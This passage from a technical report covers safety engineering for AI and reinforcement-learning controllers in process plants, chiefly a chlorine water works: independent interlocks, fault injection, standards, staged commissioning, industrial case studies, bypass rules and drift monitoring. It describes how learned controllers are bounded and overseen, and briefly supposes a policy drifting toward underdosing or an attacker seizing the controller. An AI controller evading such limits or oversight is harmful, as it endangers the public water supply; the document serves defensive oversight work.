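| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 |

Asking the model to review its own proposals made the results slightly worse. The same happened with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, where stops rose from 13 to 15. The fixed rules cut the smaller model's stops to 7. Small differences mean little, because the researchers ran each combination only once.

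These figures mainly show how often an interlock had to act and are weak evidence that interlocks would work in a real plant. The simulated interlocks read the true state of the process, so a faulty sensor could affect the controller but not the interlocks. The simulated clock also stopped while the agent was deciding, and the 30-minute simulation used an exact copy of the plant.

The benchmark does reproduce one failure that a test of the logic alone would miss. An interlock may command a hydrogen vent valve to open fully while a fault keeps it from opening more than a fifth of the way. A test that checked only the command would pass, so engineers should also check the simulated pressure.

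### Injecting faults with the real controller hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real PLC and safety logic to a simulated plant. A computer running the tank model produces the electrical signals that the analysers and flow meters would send, and reads the commands to the pumps and valves. The test can reveal errors in signal scaling, timing and communication that a software-only simulation would miss.

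These tests run in real time, so 2,995 one-day runs would take more than eight years. Engineers use them for selected faults instead:

| Fault | How to inject it | Required result at the chlorine works |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Hold two outlet analysers at exactly 1.00 mg/L while the simulated residual falls | The logic marks both as invalid after ten minutes and trips a minute later |
| Lost link | Unplug the learned controller's network cable | The PLC switches to the fallback controller without a sudden change in dose |
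| Sudden load | Raise chlorine demand from 0.3 to 0.8 mg/L with the setpoint stuck at 1.3 mg/L | The constraint loop raises the dose, and the interlock trips if the outlet still reaches 0.82 mg/L |
| Extreme commands | Request doses of 0, −1 and 1,000 mg/L, and send an invalid number | The setpoint stays between 1.15 and 4.5 mg/L and obeys the rate limit |
| False flow reading | Hold one flow meter at 500 cubic metres an hour while the true flow falls to 100 | The feed cap follows the other meter |
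| Power failure | Switch the safety logic off and on during a trip | The outlet stays closed until somebody resets the interlock |

A calculation such as zero divided by zero can produce a special value called "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so a clamp that replaces a dose if it is greater than 4.5 or less than 1.15 would let the value through. The PLC has to test for it separately and switch to the fallback controller if it finds it.

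Engineers should also test faults in combination, especially where one could hide another. The six faults in the table make 15 pairs. Testing every single fault and every pair would take 42 hours at two hours a test, which is reasonable for a system that will run for years.

### What the standards ask for

IEC 61511 builds on IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, such as model checking, according to how critical a component is, while IEC 61511 recommends them for specifying requirements. IEC 61511 also calls for the people who validate critical software to be independent of those who write it. A team that includes at least one senior person from outside the design project has to assess the safety system before the plant introduces any hazard.

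Neither standard makes it easy to put a learned model inside an interlock. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and the low-chlorine interlock must meet SIL 2.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by its role. A learned model that estimated chlorine for the interlock would be part of the safety function and need the strongest evidence. A controller outside the safety function belongs in a lower class, but it belongs in the lowest only if separation and limits on its behaviour keep it from affecting that function. The controller at the chlorine works cannot change the interlock, but it does influence how often the interlock has to act, so it is safer to assume that the controller affects the safety function indirectly.

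The report also distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. As a technical report, it contains only guidance, so nobody can certify a product to it. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone who wants to cite it in a plant contract should check its status first.

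### The written safety argument

A safety argument connects the test results to the claim that the plant is safe enough to start. For the low-chlorine hazard, the main claim is that badly disinfected water will reach the town at most 0.001 times a year. It depends on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| A residual of 0.63 mg/L disinfects the water at flows up to 500 cubic metres an hour | CT calculation and tracer test | Colder water, higher pH or changes to the tank |
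| The logic closes the outlet whenever two analysers are low or invalid for a minute | Model checking and factory test | A program change or a mistake in the requirement |
| The outlet closes within seven minutes | Site test | A slower sample line or valve |
| No controller output can lower the residual by more than 0.14 mg/L in that time | Reachability analysis and records of demand | Faster changes in the water or a looser rate limit |
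| The interlock fails at most once in a hundred demands | Reliability calculation, which gives about 0.004 | Shared faults or missed proof tests |
| Underdosing begins at most once a year | Simulation, fault injection and plant records | Retraining or a change in the source water |

Retraining affects only the last claim, provided the update changes nothing outside the controller. That claim also has the weakest evidence, so the engineers should calculate how wrong it can be before the main claim becomes false. The operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten, and the interlock fails four times in 1,000 demands. The main claim therefore remains true if underdosing begins no more than 2.5 times a year. If the operator's response were not counted, the limit would be one underdosing event every four years, and the works would not be ready to start.

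Model checking and the factory test both compare the program with the written requirement, so they must not count as independent evidence that the limit is safe. If the requirement gives the wrong trip point, a program that follows it will still pass both, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the error. A reviewer should recalculate the trip point from the permit and the site measurements without using the designers' spreadsheet.

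## Commissioning, periodic testing and change control

The safety argument for the chlorine works holds only if underdosing begins no more than 2.5 times a year. Simulation is weak evidence of that, and operating the plant can provide better evidence. Engineers therefore hand control to a learned controller in stages, with every limit in force from the first day.

### Four stages

At first the controller receives live readings and calculates doses, but nobody uses those doses. Next, operators review the calculated doses and enter the ones they accept. The controller then controls the plant within narrow bounds, which engineers later widen.

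CISA and ASD's ACSC, in the guidance they published with other agencies in December 2025, want operators to test an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. The guidance is voluntary. It sets no pass marks, so each plant has to write its own. The chlorine works might use these:

| Stage | What staff must see before the next stage | What sends the controller back a stage |
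|---|---|---|
| Watching | Acceptable doses through at least one storm and one cold spell, with an explanation for every odd one | Doses that nobody can explain (back to the simulator) |
| Advising | Three months in which no accepted dose took the residual below 0.90 mg/L | Operators reject more than one dose in ten |
| Narrow bounds: within 0.1 mg/L of the fallback controller's dose, in staffed hours only | Three months without a low-chlorine alert, and a successful handover to the fallback on every shift | Any interlock trip, or a failed handover |
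| Wider bounds | Not applicable | Any interlock trip, or a lasting rise in corrections by the safety filter |

When a controller only monitors the plant, its decisions don't affect the readings it receives. If it proposes too little chlorine, the operator's dose still reaches the water, and the next reading looks normal. Engineers should therefore use the tank model to estimate the chlorine residual that each proposed dose would have produced.

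Records from the advising stage are biased in a different way. Operators enter only the recommended doses they agree with, so the records contain no results for the others. Staff should log each rejection with a reason and watch for operators who accept every recommendation, because they aren't really checking them.

In the narrow stage, the fallback controller keeps calculating its own dose, and the PLC holds the learned controller's dose within a narrow band around it. The lower side of this band should stay at 0.1 mg/L even in the last stage. The fallback aims for a residual of 1.0 mg/L, so a dose 0.1 mg/L lower leaves 0.90 mg/L, the safety filter's minimum. A dose 0.3 mg/L lower would leave 0.70 mg/L and trip the interlock. Engineers can relax other limits instead, by letting the learned controller go further above the fallback's dose, run at night or stay on during storms. Relaxing one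 limit at a time lets them identify the cause of any new problem.

Three months without a failure prove very little about rare failures, because by the same calculation as for clean simulations they are compatible with a true rate of up to 12 a year. To be 95 per cent confident that underdosing begins less than 2.5 times a year, the works needs about 14 months without a case, all under the same policy. The stages mainly reveal gross faults while the limits and the operators can still contain them.

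Managers should agree on the conditions for returning to the previous control method before the learned controller starts running. If they wait until it has produced months of savings, someone can always argue that the latest trip was a special case.

### Yokogawa's controllers in Japan and Saudi Arabia

The most fully described staged start-up took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

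Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a talk by an ENEOS manager at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. The team trained the controller on a simulator, and engineers checked its behaviour against plant data. If they could not explain an action, or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained the controller. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Yokogawa (2022) adds that the team checked what the controller would have done during past problems, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

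Closed-loop control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. ENEOS reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa was a little more guarded, writing in its announcement that "basically, no human intervention was required". ENEOS formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing, according to Yokogawa (2023). By the 2026 talk, the controller had run for more than four years, and ENEOS reported about 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control.

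Unlike most controllers in this report, which send setpoints to control loops, this one sets valve positions directly. The plant kept it within rule-based limits, left the existing alarms and interlocks active, and let operators switch it off. Neither Control Global nor Yokogawa reports whether any of these limits ever acted. The record is therefore good evidence that the controller can run the column, but it does not show whether the protection around it works.

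Thirty-five days without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 31 failures a year. Four years without a failure lower that upper limit to about 0.75 a year, but only if the records of all the controller's versions are combined. They probably should not be, because the plant started a new version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown.

In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff described several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who doubt a controller should be able to stop it without asking, and a plant can make this clear during commissioning by having every shift switch the controller off at least once. The staff also said they could return to the current model if a new one did not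 work, which is a sensible rule for any plant that retrains its controller.

Yokogawa has since installed several controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, in the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers trained them on a detailed simulator, introduced them one part of the unit at a time, and left the plant's interlocks "fully intact". In preliminary results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity. The article gives no independent measurement or count of interlock trips. It also claims that the controllers can adapt to situations outside their training, but a plant's limits should not depend on such claims.

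### Drayton Valley and Gold Bar

Drayton Valley, a Canadian town of about 8,000 people, began with a separate pilot plant. *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) describes a small copy of the town's drinking-water plant, in the same building and with the same source water but more sensors. The treated water went to the drain, and *ISL Adapt* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2021) confirms that it went into the sewage system so that the experiments could not affect the town's supply.

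Liu's description of the dosing controls shows why engineers should test every limit on the real equipment. The pilot had a setting called DOSMAX, which a programmer could easily mistake for a ceiling. The plant actually used it to scale the dose:

dosing rate = 10 × setpoint ÷ DOSMAX

If DOSMAX was smaller than the setpoint, the pump ran at its maximum of 10 millilitres a minute. With a setpoint of 5, lowering DOSMAX from 10 to 4 would therefore have doubled the dose from 5 to 10 millilitres a minute.

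The pilot also showed how long staff have to wait before judging a change in the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so filters can catch them. The organic-carbon reading in the filtered water took about 30 minutes to respond and about three hours to level off.

In their prediction study, Coblin and colleagues used the pilot for what amounts to a monitoring-only stage. They prepared tests on data from one week, one month and three months after the training period, because rain, temperature, filter condition and sensor drift all change how the plant behaves. Engineers can test a learned controller the same way while it runs without controlling the plant, to find out how quickly it goes out of date.

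At the town's main plant, a controller from RLCore now sets the coagulant dose. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reported in June 2025 that the AI was in control, on servers at the plant, and that operators set the ranges within which it could make changes. The best-known result is a 13 per cent saving, but the sources describe it differently:

- RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* gives 13 per cent as the cut in chemical use in one place and in chemical costs in another.
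- The same page puts the improvement in response time, from 12 hours to one, at 95 per cent, although the correct figure is 92.
- Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* lists 13 per cent less chemical and 15 per cent less water wasted in cleaning the filters, but as gains that "are possible".

A manager from the town also says in an RLCore press release that chemical use is down. None of these sources explains how anyone allowed for changes in the river, and cleaner river water would also have needed less coagulant. Alternating between the learned controller and the old method, as in the cooling trials, would have given a fairer comparison.

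In Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), an RLCore engineer says that the company agrees hard limits with the operators before an agent goes live, and that the AI is then "programmed to stay within them". As with RLCore's published list of guardrails, it is unclear what enforces these limits. If the agent's own programming is the only enforcement, the limits fail the test of independence. The PLC may well enforce them too, but the article does not mention it. None of the accounts reports whether a limit has acted.

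RLCore's work for EPCOR, a utility in Edmonton, controls odour with a scrubber that washes hydrogen sulfide, which smells of rotten eggs, out of the plant's air. Water Equipment Registry's *RLCore*, a trade directory entry, places the project at the Gold Bar wastewater plant and reports that median removal rose from about 81 to 90.2 per cent while chemical costs fell by about 25 per cent. RLCore's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* describes what appears to be the same project, without naming the plant. The controller adjusts the setpoints for acidity, oxidation potential and water flow.

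According to that case study, efficiency stays "safely above the 90% threshold". But if the median is 90.2 per cent, half the readings are below that, and a large share could be under 90. The savings are also uncertain, because RLCore's home page gives a different figure, a 47 per cent cut in scrubber chemicals at EPCOR, though the two figures may cover different scrubbers or periods.

The improvement could still be real and useful. Raising removal from 81 to 90.2 per cent would roughly halve the hydrogen sulfide that escapes. EPCOR's continuous air quality measurements near Gold Bar could help confirm the improvement. The directory lists two limits on the agent, operator override and guardrails that keep it within known safe regions, but does not report whether either was put into use.

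### How often to test an interlock

A stuck outlet valve causes no trouble until the interlock tries to close it, so staff cannot notice the fault in normal operation. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals such hidden failures. If they occur at a steady rate, and staff repair whatever each test finds, a failed device has been out of action for half the test interval on average:

average failure probability ≈ hidden-failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

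Suppose an interlock develops hidden failures at a rate of 0.01 a year. If it is tested every year, its average failure probability is 0.005, which is below the maximum of 0.01 set by the hazard analysis. Testing it only every four years raises the average to 0.02, which exceeds that maximum.

The interlock at the chlorine works has several parts, and the engineers estimated its failure probability at about 0.004. If that figure assumes yearly tests, testing every two years raises it to just over 0.010. The probability more than doubles because the chance that two analysers have failed independently grows with the square of the interval. The limit on underdosing events in the safety argument then falls from 2.5 a year to slightly less than one.

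Few tests find everything. Suppose a yearly test finds 90 per cent of the hidden failures in the interlock with a rate of 0.01, and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years:

0.9 × 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.0095

The small share of failures that the test misses accounts for more than half of the total. For example, a test that only commands the valve to close would miss a blocked sample line. The works should repeat the full site test, including the sample lines, before anyone cleans or calibrates the analysers. A test done after servicing would show only that freshly serviced analysers work.

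It also helps to use different test dates for devices that do the same job. If the outlet valve and the pump cut-off each develop 0.04 hidden failures a year, the chance that both have failed averages about 0.0005 when their yearly tests fall on the same day and about 0.0003 when they are six months apart. As with staggered calibrations, separate dates also make a shared mistake less likely.

The outlet has to close during the test, so the reservoir must supply the town. The best time is at night, when demand is lowest and the reservoir lasts 20 hours. The fallback controller should run the process during the test, and staff must keep the artificial readings out of the training data, or the learned controller will train on chlorine values that the tank never had.

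The fallback controller also needs testing, since it may otherwise sit unused for months. Running the plant on it for one day a month would reveal most faults and give operators practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

### Bypasses

Staff sometimes have to disable an interlock for a repair or a test, and the time it is disabled counts towards its failure probability. An interlock that is out of service for 88 hours a year is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, which uses up the entire allowance of 0.01 before any equipment faults are counted.

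A plant can keep bypasses under control with four rules. Take the flow switch that stops the hypochlorite pump when no water is flowing, and suppose that it needs replacing:

- **Permission:** the operations supervisor signs for this one switch. The technician who wants the bypass cannot also approve it.
- **Time limit:** the bypass ends after four hours. If the work takes longer, the supervisor has to approve it again, and a cap on the total prevents endless renewals.
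- **Substitute protection:** the works runs on the fallback controller, and an operator stands by the pump to cut its power if the flow stops.
- **Record:** the log shows who disabled the switch, why and for how long. It also shows who tested the new switch before the works relied on it again.

The low-chlorine interlock is stricter still, because nobody may bypass it while water flows to customers.

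A controller that learns in service should stop learning during a bypass. With the flow switch disabled, it would be collecting data from a plant that lacks one of its normal protections, and nobody has reviewed what it might learn from that data.

### Two accidents

In August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The plant was restarting a unit after a long shutdown, during which the company had installed a new control system. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had bypassed an interlock that was supposed to keep the pesticide methomyl out of the vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough to break it down safely. The methomyl accumulated and then decomposed in a runaway reaction.

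The vessel's heater was too weak and needed upgrading, but operators had long bypassed the interlock instead. Bayer had also not trained them properly on the new control system. Anyone reviewing a log of bypasses would have seen the same interlock off at one start-up after another.

The fatal fluoride overfeed at Hooper Bay, Alaska, in 1992 more closely resembles the chlorine works. Investigators measured 150 milligrams of fluoride per litre in the water; the US limit is 4. They blamed an unreliable control system, a route by which concentrated fluoride could enter the well, and a failure to respond to high fluoride readings. A wired pump cut-off and an anti-siphon device guard against the first two causes. The third shows that measuring fluoride protects people only if a person or device acts on the readings.

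The accidents are relevant to learned controllers, although neither involved one, because both plants had lost, or never had, the kind of protection that is supposed to make an unreliable controller tolerable.

### Changes that need review

Once the works is running, people will keep changing it. Some changes that look small affect the limits a great deal:

| Change at the chlorine works | Effect on the limits | What to repeat |
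|---|---|---|
| Retraining the controller on newer data | None, if the update changes nothing else | Simulation and fault tests, then the narrow bounds |
| New outlet analysers that take five minutes to settle instead of two | The response takes ten minutes, so the trip point rises from 0.82 to 0.88 mg/L | The trip-point calculation and the site test |
| A revised permit that credits the filters with 2-log instead of 2.5-log | The lowest residual doubles to about 1.27 mg/L, and the trip point rises to at least 1.46 | Everything, starting with the hazard analysis |
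| A rate limit of 0.2 mg/L per five minutes instead of 0.1 | The residual could fall by 0.28 mg/L in seven minutes, so the trip point rises to 0.96 mg/L | The reachability analysis and the trip-point calculation |

With the new analysers, the trip point would be above the alert level of 0.85 mg/L, so the interlock would stop the water before the outlet alert sounded. The revised permit would put the trip point above the controller's current target of 1.0 mg/L. Every other level would have to move too, and the controller would have to work with residuals that were rare in its training data, so it should go back to monitoring the plant without controlling it.

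The looser rate limit is the easiest change to approve by mistake, because it takes one line of code and a supplier might request it to help the controller respond faster to storms. But the new trip point would be 0.96 mg/L, above the filter's minimum of 0.90 mg/L, so the interlock would stop the supply at residuals that the filter allows. The works could instead let the dose rise faster and leave the limit on falls unchanged.

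Retraining should be reviewed even though it doesn't change the limits, because it can change how often the limits act. The reviewer should compare the new policy with the old one on the same recorded conditions and look closely wherever the doses differ. The old version should stay ready to load.

Plant operators can learn of some changes only from their suppliers. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to require suppliers by contract to disclose the AI features in their products and report any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action.

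### Controllers that keep learning

Some products, such as the controller described in RLCore's *RL Tune*, learn continuously and write new setpoints within limits that the operators set. Nobody can approve every update to such a controller, so the plant has to approve the way it learns instead.

The review before start-up should cover the learning algorithm and its objective, the instruments it reads and the setpoints it writes, how far one update may change the policy, and which data the algorithm must ignore. Any later change to these goes through change control, but policy updates made by the algorithm do not, provided the PLC limits hold whatever the controller does.

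Each night, a program at the works could run the latest policy on 200 recorded situations, including storms and faulty sensors, and compare its doses with those of the version that the engineers approved. If any dose differs by more than 0.2 mg/L, the program stops the learning and restores the approved version. The comparison must always be with the approved version, because comparing with the previous day's would miss a drift of 0.01 mg/L a day, which reaches 0.3 mg/L in a month. The learning algorithm should not train on these 200 cases, or the policy could perform well on them and badly elsewhere.

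CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly recommend keeping a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup. They also want the AI's inputs and outputs logged under an identity distinct from any person's or other machine's. At the chlorine works, the log would show whether an operator, the fallback controller or the learned controller had changed the dose.

The agencies also suggest that a plant can shift its software safety thresholds from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection as it gains experience. This is reasonable for alarms, but an absolute limit should stay fixed. An anomaly detector flags unusual readings, and after a month of slowly falling chlorine, a low residual is no longer unusual.

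### When to hand control back

The agencies want operators to define thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. The chlorine works already switches to its fallback controller when the learned controller stops responding or an input is invalid. It could add two thresholds for a controller that is running normally but badly:

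- The outlet residual averages less than 0.90 mg/L for 30 minutes.
- The safety filter corrects more than half of the controller's doses in an hour.

The PLC should apply these thresholds itself, because the agencies warn that problems with an AI system in active control can escalate before operators notice them. Only a person should be able to switch the learned controller back on.

A learned controller also adds new ways for a plant to fail. The agencies want the plant's safety and incident procedures to cover these failures and to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. For the chlorine works, the failures would include an update that loads only partly, a controller that trains on readings taken during calibration, a supplier that stops supporting the product, and an attacker who takes over the controller. If an attacker does take over, staff need to disconnect the controller, because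 switching to the fallback leaves the attacker inside the network.

### Signs of trouble

A plant can stay within its limits for months while its protection weakens. Staff can often see the weakening in the records before anything trips.

If the safety filter normally corrects the controller once a week and corrections are independent, five or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 270. Five in a week is therefore a good reason to investigate. But corrections tend to come in groups, and one storm might explain all five, so staff should look at what triggered each group as well as at the total.

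The works should record the lowest outlet residual of each day to show whether the margin above the trip point is shrinking. If the lowest residual is typically 0.94 mg/L in March and 0.88 mg/L in June, the margin has halved from 0.12 to 0.06 mg/L without an alarm, because both values are above the alert level of 0.85 mg/L. The cause might be warmer water, a drifting analyser or a policy that has learned to use less chlorine.

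A single request to widen a bound may be justified, particularly if the original bound was a guess. But if requests to widen the same bound arrive every few months, either the bound does not suit the plant or the controller keeps reaching it. The works should keep refused requests on file with approved ones, and compare each proposed bound with the one in the original safety argument. Three successive increases of 10 per cent raise a bound by 33 per cent, and a reviewer who sees only the latest request may approve a bound that nobody would have accepted at the start.
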